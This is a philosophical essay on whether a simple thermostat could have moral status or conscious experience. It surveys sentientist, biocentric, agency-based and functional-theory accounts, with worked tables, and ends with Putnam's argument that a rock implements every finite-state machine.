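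Andrews's other example, from the film *Aliens*, is better. The android pilot is torn in half, and viewers are horrified until they see that it is made of wires, is not suffering and does not mind the damage. Andrews says we then lose moral interest in the android, even though it has many beliefs and goals on a functionalist account of intentionality. He considers the explanation that a thing matters morally only if it can care about what happens to it. Plumwood could not accept this explanation, because she held that any intentional capacity deserves respect.

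Andrews admits that the dispute is hard to take further when the two sides don't share the intuitions that are supposed to settle it. It also matters how much Plumwood's position commits us to. She wanted equal standing for everything in nature, and granting that to a thermostat would be startling. But Andrews argues that Plumwood's account allows us to rank things by the number or complexity of their intentional capacities. Someone could then grant the thermostat a claim so slight that it hardly ever mattered. To show that it has no claim at all, we need an account of caring, or of whatever else the thermostat lacks.

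### Feeling

The most common answer is that the thermostat does not feel anything. A dog shut out of the kitchen is frustrated and perhaps hungry, but as far as anyone can tell, opening a window does nothing to the thermostat except bend its strip.

Narrow sentientism holds that a being has moral status if and only if it can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Broad sentientism holds that the capacity for any experience is necessary and sufficient. Chalmers, who first used these names, now prefers "affective" and "consciousness" sentientism. If thermostats have no experience, both views exclude them. The views disagree about an imaginary thermostat that feels faint warmth but neither likes nor dislikes it. It would have some moral status on the broad view only.

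To test whether consciousness matters, Chalmers imagines zombies, which are as much like human beings as possible but have no conscious experience. If a runaway trolley will hit either one conscious human or five zombies, he would save the human. He is unsure whether to save one conscious chicken or a whole planet of zombies, but in practice he would save the zombies. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, he says, would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies instead of one chicken. The same calculation would apply to thermostats, but with a much smaller chance. If that chance were one in a billion, a billion thermostats would matter as much as one chicken. Chalmers is unsure about zombies partly because they might have intelligence, rationality and agency, which could matter without consciousness, and a thermostat has hardly any of these.

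Chalmers argues against the narrow view using Vulcans, his name for the conscious beings described earlier who have projects but feel neither pleasure nor pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. To support this, he imagines humans whose pleasures and pains are extremely weak. If they matter as much as other people, it is hard to see how removing the last trace of feeling could make such a large moral difference. If they matter much less, then real people with muted feelings matter less than people with strong ones, which Chalmers also finds monstrous.

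Declan Smithies defends the narrow view in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. He argues that destroying a rainforest to shorten a commute would also be monstrous, although a rainforest has no welfare. Things can matter because of what they mean to others, so our horror at killing a Vulcan does not show that Vulcans have moral status. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan still seems about as bad if we stipulate that its death affects nobody else.

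Smithies then describes the Blob, which drifts along the ocean floor and has sensations and simple thoughts, such as "That is red". It is indifferent to red things and to its own survival. Smithies cannot see how anything could make the Blob's life go better or worse for it. But the Blob is conscious and has no feelings of pleasure or displeasure, so by definition it is a Vulcan. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to think that even a simple experience of light confers partial moral status, but he is open to being wrong.

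Smithies does not want to rest his case on the Blob alone, so he offers an argument:

1. A being can be better or worse off only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it justifying reasons to act.
2. Such attitudes give it these reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in what it desires.
3. So a being can be better or worse off only if it is disposed to feel pleasure.

Step 1 rests on the idea that what is good for someone must appeal to them in some way. Smithies takes this from the philosopher Peter Railton, who wrote that good and bad would have no place in a universe of stones because "nothing matters to stones". For step 2, he uses Warren Quinn's example of radioman, who turns on any radio he sees is off. Radioman does not want to hear music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning on radios or from the thought of it. Quinn thought that this disposition explained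 why radioman turns on radios but gave him no reason to do so. Smithies concludes that being driven towards a result is not the same as desiring it, and that a radio's being on is in no way good for radioman.

A thermostat is like radioman without his other beliefs and desires, such as those that keep him from pressing a button he thinks is wired to explosives. If his drive gives him no stake in radios, it is hard to see how the thermostat's much simpler drive gives it a stake in the temperature.

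The radioman example can support this conclusion even if Smithies is wrong about pleasure. Quinn's own diagnosis was that radioman does not think that turning on radios leads to anything good. Smithies answers that such a belief can only pass on justification it has already received, so it cannot be the original source of reasons. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, finds this unconvincing because Smithies does not show that only feelings can justify beliefs about value, when intuition or testimony might also justify them. Chalmers adds that beliefs about value seem no worse off in this respect than beliefs about mathematics. A Vulcan who thinks that science is important may therefore have a reason to pursue it, in which case step 2 is false. The thermostat does not think anything is important, so it has nothing at stake on this account either.

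Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, raises a problem for any view that ties moral status too closely to having good or bad experiences. He imagines Constanze, whose illness has left her conscious but in a state that is neither good nor bad for her. If a treatment would let her enjoy life again and we could easily provide it, we would clearly wrong her by withholding it. Yet she currently has no valuable experiences and no immediate capacity for them. She has a more remote capacity in the sense that treatment would restore it, but in that sense a frozen embryo has one too, and so might a thermostat that engineers could one day rebuild into something that feels.

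Van der Deijl proposes that consciousness gives a being a level of welfare. Constanze's level is zero, while a rock has no level, much as a room at 0 °C has a temperature and the number seven does not. This view excludes the thermostat and counts Constanze as having welfare, but it also seems to include the Blob, so it will not satisfy Smithies.

### What an open window would feel like

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the thermostat does feel something. Its behaviour might seem to show what it feels. It runs the heater when the room is cold and stops when the room is warm, so perhaps cold distresses it. But the same behaviour fits quite different feelings:

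| What the thermostat feels | What the heater does | What a night with the window open is like for it |
|---|---|---|
| Distress whenever the room is too cold | On below 19.5 °C, off above 20.5 °C | Hours of distress |
| Pleasure whenever the heater is running | On below 19.5 °C, off above 20.5 °C | Hours of pleasure |
| Nothing | On below 19.5 °C, off above 20.5 °C | Nothing |

Each hypothesis predicts exactly the same behaviour, so watching the thermostat cannot favour any of them. In terms of probability, the odds of distress against pleasure after watching it equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

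P(behaviour | distress) / P(behaviour | pleasure) = 1.

If we had no reason to expect one feeling over the other before observing the thermostat's behaviour, we still have none afterwards. Closing the window to help the thermostat would then be as likely to make it feel worse as better. A panpsychist who thinks that electrons have feelings faces the same difficulty, because the repulsion between two electrons fits a dislike of being close together as well as it fits enjoyment of being pushed apart.

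Basl makes a similar point about computers in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*. He argues that even if a computer had attitudes, we would have no more reason to think it enjoys doing what its programmers made it do than to think it hates it. He infers that we are excused if we frustrate wishes we have no way of discovering. But we can be excused for doing something wrong, so this does not show that the computer has no moral status.

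The symmetry is much weaker in animals. A dog with a broken leg yelps, guards the leg and learns to avoid whatever hurt it, and a dog enjoying itself behaves differently. As Basl notes, we also share ancestors and much of our physiology with other animals, and we know from our own experience what some of their bodily states feel like. None of this applies to a thermostat, which has two states and does not learn.

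A theory of feeling could imply that a thermostat has something at stake. If unpleasantness were just a signal that drives a system to close a gap, then a room below the set point would be unpleasant for the thermostat by definition. Chalmers mentions similar proposals, which identify feelings with reward in a machine that learns by trial and error, and calls them speculative. Evidence for such a theory would have to come from creatures whose feelings we can find out about in some other way, not from the thermostat's behaviour.

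### Being alive and being in need

Biocentrists think a living thing can have something at stake without feeling anything. Pouring acid on a maple is bad for the maple whether or not anyone minds, though maples almost certainly feel nothing. Kenneth Goodpaster argued in 1978 that being alive is what makes something worth moral consideration, and that the capacity for pleasure and pain is a means by which some living things meet their needs. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor described each organism as a centre of life that pursues its own good in its own way. In 1998, Gary Varner based the interests of plants on the functions their parts evolved to perform.

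On all three accounts, the thermostat lacks moral status because it is not an organism. But a thermostat's parts also work towards an end, so a biocentrist needs to explain why being an organism makes a moral difference. Biocentrists usually answer that a machine's ends are derivative, because they come from the people who made it.

Basl thinks this answer conflates two claims. One is that machines exist only because we have a use for them. But this is also true of many crops, and a drought is bad for a field of maize even after the farmer has abandoned it. The other is that we can explain a machine's ends only by mentioning its designer's intentions. But we may also have to mention parents' intentions to explain their child's ambitions, and a promotion still benefits the child when she grows up. Breeders' intentions also help to explain why modern dogs are as they are. Basl concludes that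 machines have interests if organisms without feeling do, which he calls the Comparable Welfare Thesis. The thesis is conditional, so it does not imply that trees or thermostats have interests.

The child is a weaker example than the others because a grown child has desires and feelings of her own, which make the promotion good for her whatever her parents intended. The maize is a better comparison, and it suggests that the origin of an end matters less than biocentrists have assumed.

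Hans Jonas offers a different way to separate organisms from machines, based on the needs that come with metabolism. A living body constantly replaces its matter by taking in food and air and getting rid of waste, and if it stops for long, it ceases to exist. A machine exists whether or not it is running, so somebody can switch a thermostat off in May and on again in October without harming it. A thermostat also regulates the room instead of itself, whereas a sparrow's feeding and shivering keep the sparrow alive.

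An organism's dependence on a constant exchange of matter explains why a sparrow might have something to lose that a thermostat does not, which merely saying that the sparrow is alive does not explain. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock to recharge is a harder case, because it also keeps itself going. Jonas could answer that a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery still exists and will work again once somebody charges it, while a starved sparrow will not revive. But dried seeds can stay alive for years with almost no metabolism and then sprout. A candle flame, meanwhile, exists only by consuming wax and oxygen, and hardly anyone thinks it has a stake in burning, so dependence on a constant exchange of matter does not seem sufficient. Perhaps the organism must also act to keep the exchange going, but plants do this using sensors and feedback, much as a thermostat controls temperature.

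Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of need is enough for moral status. Nye and Yoldas, in *Artificial Moral Patients*, grant that things can be good or bad for bacteria and cars by affecting how they function, but deny that these are benefits and harms in the morally important sense in which suffering harms us. Smithies likewise says that we can damage plants and machines but not harm them. A biocentrist may think this begs the question, because it takes suffering as the model of harm.

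Basl tries to show that the answer hardly matters in practice. Someone who does not want children may choose to be sterilised. The operation frustrates the teleo interests of healthy organs but is still permissible, so a person's wishes can override interests of this kind. The case has a weakness, though, because the interests and the wishes belong to the same person, who has consented. Basl's example of destroying a million trees for research avoids this problem, but he admits that it will not persuade someone who thinks the trees matter more than the research.

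Basl also considers conflicts in which only teleo interests are at stake, as when two chess computers play each other. A bystander who did not care about the result might wonder whether to help one of them. Basl answers that we are not in this situation, because we run such matches for scientific and educational purposes. A closer test for the thermostat would be someone who finds a working one in an abandoned house and smashes it out of boredom. If this is wrong, the reason might be what it shows about the person. Basl notes that when there are several reasons against an act, it is hard to tell whether the thing's own interests add another.

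### Richer kinds of agency

If feeling is too much to ask and life is the wrong thing to ask for, perhaps a thermostat lacks moral status because its goal-seeking is so rudimentary. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, note that in a broad sense an agent is anything that senses its environment and responds, which includes thermostats. They set this sense aside and distinguish three more demanding levels of agency, each of which might be enough for moral status without consciousness:

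| Level | What it takes | What it might add morally |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Pursuing goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions | Desires whose frustration makes the agent worse off |
| Reflective | Accepting or rejecting one's own beliefs and desires | Preferences about one's own desires and relationships |
| Rational | Judging whether one's beliefs and actions are justified, and adopting principles | The ability to make agreements, and a claim to respect |

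A thermostat clearly fails the second and third tests. Whether it fails the first depends on what counts as a belief. McCarthy attributed three beliefs and a goal to it, and on his understanding of those words it might pass.

Nye and Yoldas offer a stricter test. They argue that, whatever theory of well-being we accept, only something with mental states can benefit or suffer harm in the morally important sense, and that mental states require beliefs or goals that can combine flexibly with many others. They take their account of belief from the philosopher J. T. Whyte: a state represents that P if it tends to combine with the system's goals to cause behaviour that would achieve those goals if P were true. For example, Mary's belief that there is a desk in her room combines with her wish to have exactly one desk, and leads her to refuse a friend's offer of another.

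On its own, Whyte's definition seems to apply to the thermostat. When the strip bends to the position for "too cold", it combines with the goal of 20 °C to turn on the heater, which achieves the goal if the room really is too cold. But the strip combines with only this one goal and causes one kind of behaviour, whereas Mary's belief can combine with many goals. It might also lead her to sit down and write a letter, or to sell the desk when she needs money.

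The thermostat also fails Whyte's test for basic goals. If I have an urge to taste cherries, tasting them removes the urge and makes me more likely to repeat whatever got me the cherries. Warming the room makes the thermostat stop heating, but it does not make the thermostat any more likely to turn on the heater next time. A device that adjusted its own schedule according to how well it had worked might pass this part of the test and still fail the test of flexibility.

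These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so Nye and Yoldas can exclude the thermostat without saying exactly what would be enough. In 2021 they thought AI systems almost certainly failed to meet them too, because each could do only a narrow range of tasks. General-purpose AI systems have since made that reason obsolete.

Other philosophers claim that some kinds of agency are enough. Delon (2023), in *Agential value*, argues that an agent can have welfare, and therefore moral status, without being sentient. Things are good or bad for it because they promote or frustrate its aims, or because they involve planning, deciding, exploring or playing. He calls such beings "sites of valence" although they feel nothing, so by "valence" he means things going well or badly, not how an experience feels. Delon says that computers and cars do not have moral status, and presumably he would say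 the same of thermostats, which do not plan, decide, explore or play. But thermostats do have aims in the thin sense of the previous section. If frustrating an aim were enough to make something bad for an agent, opening the window would be bad for the thermostat. Delon therefore needs a notion of agency that excludes simple regulators, and a reason why the additional features it requires make a thwarted aim a harm.

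Mogensen avoids this problem because he does not claim that agents without feeling can be harmed. He imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is good, and acts on them, but never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. Mogensen thinks nothing can be good or bad for someone who has no feelings about anything. Even so, he thinks we could wrong Artemis by interfering with her choices, because not all our duties to people concern their welfare. Secretly adding meat to a vegan housemate's lentil stew is wrong even if the meat does her good, and even if she avoids it for moral reasons and not for her own benefit. It violates her authority to run her own life. If we owe people this respect for their autonomy, Mogensen sees no reason not to owe it to Artemis.

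His view also explains why killing a Vulcan would be wrong without implying that even minimal consciousness confers much moral status. He describes a filter feeder fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is a low, muffled tone that never changes. He is not sure that it has a higher moral status than an unconscious organism beside it, and thinks any difference would be small. The thermostat lacks both this experience and autonomy. It cannot consider whether 20 °C is a good temperature, so turning the dial to 18 does not override its judgement.

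Mogensen leaves open whether Artemis must be conscious for her autonomy to matter. One could say that autonomy confers moral status only on conscious beings, but he worries that this resembles a prejudice against the unconscious. Smithies thinks radioman has no reason to turn on radios unless he can take pleasure in the thought of it, however much functional complexity we add to his drive to do so. On this view, Artemis's judgements could not give her the stake that the thermostat lacks. The disagreement is about whether judging something to be good without feeling anything about it can give a being reasons of its own.

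### "Too simple"

Complexity itself surely does not confer moral status, though many people's first reaction is that a thermostat is too simple for its supposed preferences to matter. The blogger jackmastermind used to accept something like this but now thinks it explains nothing. A Rube Goldberg machine, which uses an absurd chain of levers, balls and pulleys to do something trivial, matters no more than a simple machine that does the same job. Bedau's pendulum, with its waterfall and its traffic sensors on the Golden Gate Bridge, is far more complicated than a thermostat and has no better claim to our concern.

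The thermostat may still lack moral status because it lacks some property that only complex things have. But then the missing property is the explanation, and we need to know what it is and why it matters. jackmastermind imagines Helmut, who grew up among people with blue eyes. When Helmut meets someone with brown eyes, he ignores her welfare, because everyone he knows to matter has blue eyes. He is right about the people he knows, but that is a terrible reason to ignore her. Similarly, if we find something that people and dogs have and thermostats lack, such as a nervous system or an evolutionary history, we still need a reason to think that it makes the moral difference.

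For someone who believes in experience in the ordinary sense, the obvious answer is that a goal-seeker needs felt experience. Pain matters because it hurts, as anyone who has been in pain knows. jackmastermind cannot easily say this, because he leans towards illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness is a kind of illusion. The most natural way to explain why some preferences matter is to point to what one's own experience is like, and he worries that an illusionist cannot do this. Without that explanation, he finds it unclear why he should care whether a thermostat has a survival instinct or a capacity for language.

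An illusionist can reply that illusionism accepts that people are in pain and denies only that pain has the special inner quality we take it to have. We can still say that pain, whatever it turns out to be, is what matters and that thermostats do not have it. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. If pain is a complicated set of functions, such as detecting damage, demanding attention, driving avoidance and teaching us what to avoid, we can ask which of them matter. A thermostat has crude versions of detecting damage and driving avoidance. The illusionist needs to explain why these do not matter even a little, and saying that a thermostat is too simple only restates the claim.

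People who think a thermostat lacks experience can more easily explain why that matters than show that it is true. No one has directly observed this lack, so the claim depends on a theory of what experience requires. According to some theories of consciousness, it requires surprisingly little.

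## What functional theories of consciousness say about very simple systems

According to functional theories of consciousness, experience depends on what a system does with information, whatever it is made of. If such a theory set a condition that people and dogs meet but thermostats do not, it would give us a reason to think thermostats have no experience. Chalmers has argued that such a condition is surprisingly hard to find.

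### From dogs down to thermostats

The philosopher Dan Lloyd proposed small connectionist networks, in which simple units excite or inhibit one another, as models of consciousness. One of his examples was NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asked why the proposal should not extend to even simpler systems, such as a thermostat. A thermostat also transforms an input into an output, and it captures the distinction between hot and cold much as NETtalk captures distinctions between English sounds. Lloyd had stressed that a network can hold several pieces of information in the same units. Chalmers replied that this seems inessential, because we can imagine an injured creature that has lost every other distinction and still experiences hot and cold.

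He then looked for a requirement for consciousness that would exclude the thermostat. Requiring the ability to report experiences is too strict, since dogs cannot report theirs. Requiring the ability to think about them also seems too strict, since we apparently experience the edges of our visual field without thinking about that experience. The essential feature of colour vision seems to be that the visual system tells colours apart and makes the difference available for controlling behaviour. A thermostat does something similar with temperature.

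Chalmers thinks complexity explains experience no better than it explained moral status. Living things have to be complex only because adaptation and reproduction require it. If experience also requires complexity, we still have to find the function that complexity makes possible.

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers considers progressively simpler animals before reaching the thermostat. He sees little reason to doubt that mice have experience. They may lack a sense of self, but they perceive their surroundings much as we do, with fewer distinctions. Lizards, fish and slugs make fewer still. If experience disappeared at some point in this sequence, it might do so abruptly, in a creature that still perceived a good deal, or it might fade faster than perception, leaving creatures that perceived much and experienced little. Chalmers finds both possibilities odd. He thinks it at least as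 natural that experience gets simpler along with perception and reaches its simplest form in something like a thermostat.

Chalmers's thermostat has three states, for heating, cooling and doing nothing, so it would have three experiences. He compares them to seeing only black, only white or only grey, but adds that even this comparison credits the thermostat with too much. It would not think or be aware of itself. Some people object that they know how a thermostat works and see no room in it for experience. He replies that a complete understanding of the brain would leave no obvious room either.

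A cut-off would also look arbitrary, because it would be strange if a system with n parts had no experience and one with n + 1 parts did. Chalmers doubts that the presence of experience can be vague in the way baldness may be, with no fact about which lost hair makes a man bald.

The descent to simpler systems does not prove that experience continues all the way down. Water cooled one degree at a time still freezes at 0 °C, a point that would have looked arbitrary before anyone understood freezing. Someone who thinks that experience consists of certain brain processes can also accept borderline cases of experience, just as there are borderline cases of baldness. Chalmers says that his point about vagueness applies especially if we cannot explain experience in more basic terms. He does not claim to have shown that thermostats have experience, and he suggests conditions that might exclude them,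 such as a requirement that the system amplify the information, though he guesses that thermostats might qualify anyway. He challenges anyone who finds a conscious thermostat crazy to say which missing property makes it crazy.

### "Stuck to the wall"

In *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, Wilson (2018) accepts the challenge and begins with her own case. She argues that if she had no language and behaved only as flexibly as a cat, she would still be conscious, so she has no reason to deny consciousness to cats. If she behaved only as flexibly as a thermostat, it would be reasonable to conclude that she was not conscious, just as we conclude that corpses are not.

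Wilson calls this answer sensible but incomplete, and adds a biological one. Animals that move about have to find food, avoid harm and keep track of what belongs to them. She suggests that consciousness evolved because it helps with activities that are hard to automate, such as learning a new skill or coping with a surprise. An unconscious machine might manage them too, but it would need more energy and more breakable hardware than an animal could carry. She thinks worms and insects may well be conscious, but doubts that corals feel pain, because they are fixed to the sea floor and cannot move away from harm. She replies to Chalmers that it is crazy to think a thermostat conscious because "it is stuck to the wall". A thermostat also has no nervous system, does not compete to reproduce and has no need for a picture of the world.

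The slogan is weaker than the argument behind it, because a thermostat in a camper van travels and a robot vacuum cleaner moves itself. Wilson mainly cares about decisions. Following the biologists Marian and Richard Dawkins, she describes them as events that suddenly make future behaviour less uncertain. By that description, a thermostat may decide something whenever it clicks, so she needs a richer notion of decision that involves comparing options.

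Chalmers and Wilson also disagree about what kind of property experience is, as one of Wilson's own examples shows. Weight and wings are both useful to animals, but natural selection produced only wings. Animals have weight, which keeps them on the ground, because everything with mass has it. If experience is like wings, we should be astonished to find it in a thermostat, but if it is like weight, a thermostat could have it without having any use for it. Evidence that animals benefit from experience is consistent with either comparison.

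Wilson replies that the burden of proof lies with panpsychists, and that our failure to explain how brains produce experience does not make it likely that experience is everywhere. She thinks panpsychists are not entitled to rely on what we imagine about worms and wasps when they speak of "very simple" experience, and that without this no one can describe what the phrase means. This is a good reason not to believe that thermostats have experience, but a weaker reason to be sure that they do not.

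### What the theories require

Most scientific theories of consciousness draw on experiments in which people sometimes notice a stimulus and sometimes do not. In masking, for example, one image follows another so quickly that people do not see the earlier one, although it still affects their responses. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) reviews thirteen theories, including most of those below.

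**Global workspace theory**, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed, holds that many specialised processes in the brain compete, and that a person becomes conscious of the winner's content when it is broadcast to all the others. In a thermostat, a single signal goes to a single switch, so there is no competition and no broadcast.

**Recurrent processing theory** comes from the neuroscientist Victor Lamme. Visual signals first sweep forward through the brain without any experience, which arises only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. A thermostat's feedback mostly runs through the air of the room, outside the device, but the gap between its two thresholds requires a little feedback inside. Let H be 1 if the heater was on a moment ago and 0 if it was off, and let T be the temperature. The heater should now be on if

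(20 − T) + (H − 0.5) > 0.

A thermostat with a gap between its switching temperatures might turn the heating on below 19.5 °C and keep it on until the room reaches 20.5 °C. Its next output depends partly on its last one, so it amounts to a recurrent network with one unit. In many old models, a small magnet creates the gap by holding the contact shut. Lamme was describing recurrent processing between groups of neurons, but the requirement of recurrence alone does not specify how large the groups must be.

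Doerig and colleagues also object that, for any recurrent network, engineers could in principle build one without loops that responds to inputs in practically the same way. If surgeons replaced a patient's visual areas with such a network, the patient would go on giving the same reports, so it is hard to see how an experiment could show that the loops had been necessary for consciousness.

**Higher-order theories**, which the philosopher David Rosenthal helped develop, hold that a mental state is conscious if its owner represents being in it. A thermostat represents at most the room, not its own states. Even McCarthy, who attributed three beliefs to it, did not claim that it had beliefs about those beliefs. Chalmers objects that this condition fits reflection better than plain experience, because a dog could presumably see a ball without representing that it sees the ball.

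**Attention schema theory**, proposed by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and that people are reporting what this model represents when they say they are aware of something. A thermostat with one signal has no competing signals to select from, so it has no attention to model.

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed **unlimited associative learning** as a sign that an animal is conscious. An animal has this ability if it can learn about new combinations of features and new actions, and can build further learning on what it has learned. A rat might learn that a tone and a light together predict food, and then that a smell predicts the tone. A thermostat does not have this ability, since it responds to cold in the same way however long it has been in use. Because the ability is only a sign of consciousness,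 its absence does not prove that experience is absent.

**Free-energy accounts** come closest to describing a thermostat. The neuroscientist Karl Friston argues that anything that lasts must keep itself within a limited range of states, and that we can describe it as reducing surprise, a measure of how improbable its sensory input is according to its model. Suppose a thermostat's model is a bell curve centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Apart from a constant, its surprise at temperature T is then (T − 20)²/0.5. This comes to 0.5 at 19.5 °C and 18 at 17 °C, so the thermostat reduces its surprise by running the heater. But Friston does not think reducing surprise is enough for consciousness. He has suggested that a conscious system must also model the consequences of actions it has not yet taken, which a thermostat does not do.

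The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends **biological naturalism**, which restricts experience to living things and so is not a functional theory. Seth links experience to the way a body predicts and regulates its own condition to stay alive, so the only regulation that matters on his view is the kind living matter carries out on itself. This resembles Hans Jonas's contrast between a sparrow and a machine. Chalmers sees no reason why life should make a difference in principle, because he thinks a silicon copy of a brain could be conscious.

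In Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's **sensorimotor theory**, seeing or feeling something is an activity that draws on a grasp of how sensations change as one moves. The softness of a sponge, for instance, lies in the way it gives under the fingers. In discussing the theory, Doerig and colleagues point out that if any loop between sensing and acting were enough for consciousness, a thermostat would be conscious.

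| Theory | Minimal condition | Does a thermostat meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Signals compete, and the winner reaches the whole system | No |
| Recurrent processing | Later stages send signals back to earlier ones | Only if one unit's feedback to itself counts |
| Higher-order | The system represents its own states | No |
| Attention schema | The system models its own attention | No |
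| Unlimited associative learning | Open-ended learning, as a sign of experience | No |
| Free energy | The system reduces surprise and models its future actions | It reduces surprise but has no such model |
| Sensorimotor | The system grasps how sensation depends on action | Only if any loop counts |
| Biological naturalism | The system is alive | No |

### A workspace with four units

The thermostat fails most of these conditions, but adding a few parts would let it meet several of them. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argue that for each model they consider, some tiny network has the required features, yet nobody would want to call it conscious. Two neurons that excite each other form a recurrent network. Three connected neurons can fire in synchrony, which some theorists have proposed as the mark of consciousness. Seven are enough for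 a competition with a single winner that also supports learning. Nine neurons, in three loosely linked groups of three, can score highly on a measure of complexity that the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998.

We can build a global workspace on paper with four units. Two are sensors, one for cold and one for smoke, and the other two, C and S, form the workspace. Each workspace unit outputs 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. At each step, C adds the cold signal to its own last output, subtracts the smoke signal and S's last output, and is on if the total exceeds 0.5. S follows the same rule with cold and smoke swapped, and C and S swapped. The workspace units also send signals back to both sensors. When C is on, the cold signal grows by half and the smoke signal shrinks by half. When S is on, the reverse happens.

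| Raw signals | Before | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold 0.4, smoke 0 | Both off | C: 0.4 | Neither comes on |
| Cold 0.9, smoke 0.3 | Both off | C: 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | C comes on |
| Cold 0, smoke 0 | C on | C: 0 + 1 = 1 | C stays on |
| Cold 0.9, smoke 6 | C on | S: 3 − 1.35 − 1 = 0.65 | S comes on and C goes off |

The faint cold in the top row registers at the sensor but never enters the workspace, much as a masked image affects people who do not see it. A stronger signal enters the workspace, reaches every unit and persists after its cause has gone, until a much stronger competing signal displaces it. If we connect C to a heater and S to an alarm, we get a crude thermostat that also detects smoke. Two more units that copy the states of C and S would give it a record of which signal has its attention. On a thin reading of the higher-order and attention schema theories, this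 six-unit network would satisfy them too.

The argument against the theories is a reductio. If a theory's condition is enough for experience, the little network has experience. According to the argument, the network obviously has none, so the condition is not enough. The weak point is the claim that the network obviously has no experience. Chalmers would not accept this claim, and no one can test it. Researchers find out whether people saw a masked image by asking them or measuring their responses, and neither method would show whether four units felt anything.

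### Keeping the small networks out

Some defenders of functional theories argue that consciousness requires a large system. The neural network researcher John Taylor replied in 2007 that full consciousness occurs only in networks with many neurons. Herzog and colleagues had already imagined ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and saw no reason to think such a line more capable of consciousness than three neurons. Doerig and colleagues add that millions of neurons all doing the same thing behave like one. These examples show that size is not enough, but a theorist could still hold that consciousness requires a workspace that is also large. The theorist would then have to explain why size affects whether there is any experience at all, and not only how much.

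Other functional theories add richer conditions, such as attention or cognition. Herzog and colleagues answer that attention can consist of one extra input from a small group of cells, and that a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people do, presumably without experience. A theorist can require attention or thought of the full human kind, but Doerig and colleagues argue that we then need to know which features of human thought are essential. They argue that if the conditions are precise, tiny networks will meet them, and if they are vague, we cannot tell whether octopuses do.

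Theories based on anatomy face the same difficulty. Some researchers have tied consciousness to loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Doerig and colleagues reproduce a brain scan of a patient who lived a normal life despite greatly reduced brain volume. If other tissue performs the functions of the missing parts, proponents of the theory should say what those functions are.

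A workspace theorist could reply more modestly that the theory explains why an awake human being sees one image and not another, and was never meant to cover four-unit networks. We usually talk about causes this way. We say that striking a match lights it, even though a match will not light in a vacuum. On this reading, being in the workspace makes a content conscious if other conditions are already in place. Experiments on people cannot reveal those conditions, because awake people always meet them.

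This reply protects the theory but weakens the case against the thermostat having experience. If the theory does not apply to four units with a workspace, it does not apply to a thermostat without one either. To infer that the thermostat has no experience, we need the stronger claim that nothing has experience without a workspace. Masking experiments on humans do not establish that claim.

A few theorists accept that the small networks have some experience. Herzog and colleagues attribute this view to Lamme, who grants the networks an almost vanishing amount. Herzog and colleagues ask what happens if someone connects two networks of three neurons that each have an experience. The result might be one experience, two, or some new grouping. The human brain contains billions of such small groups, so a theorist who grants each one experience must explain why a person seems to have only one stream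 of it. Chalmers replies that one of his neurons might have experiences that are not his, just as another person's are not.

### Indicators instead of verdicts

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, draw on several scientific theories of consciousness without choosing between them. They assume that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and derive a list of indicator properties from the theories. The more of these properties a system has, the better a candidate it is for consciousness. They designed this method to assess AI systems, but it does not depend on the kind of system. The list includes recurrence, a workspace with limited capacity, global broadcast, a model of attention, and agency, which involves learning from feedback and choosing outputs in pursuit of goals.

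A thermostat with a gap between its switch-on and switch-off temperatures might count as recurrent in the weakest sense. It does not qualify for agency, because it uses feedback to pursue a goal but does not learn from it. The four-unit network would meet several of the workspace indicators, so by this method it would be a better candidate for consciousness than the thermostat, though neither would be a good one.

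In the updated version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin, Long and colleagues say that indicators can inform how confident we should be that a system is conscious. How confident we end up also depends on where we start. Suppose someone thinks there is one chance in a million that a simple device has experience, and that an indicator is ten times as common among conscious systems as among unconscious ones. Finding the indicator raises the chance to about one in a hundred thousand. But we could estimate that factor of ten only from humans and other animals whose experience we are fairly sure of, and we have no known cases among devices with a handful of parts. Someone who starts with Chalmers's sympathy for the idea that thermostats have experience and someone who starts with Wilson's scepticism will therefore still disagree after checking the indicators.

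### Putnam's rock

All these functional conditions assume that there is a fact about which organisation a physical thing has. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that there is no useful fact of this kind, because every ordinary object has every organisation. He put the claim in terms of finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. A thermostat is a physical version of one:

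| Heater now | Below 19.5 °C | 19.5 to 20.5 °C | Above 20.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | Off |
| Off | On | Off | Off |

If a rock implements every finite-state machine, including any that describes a brain, then a functional theory implies that the rock has a mind like ours.

Putnam's argument starts with machines that receive no input, such as one that alternates between states A and B. We can compare this machine with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and other influences constantly alter the rock, so it is never in the same total state twice. We can therefore group together the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes as A, and the rest as B. Under this labelling, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does. We could do the same for any other sequence.

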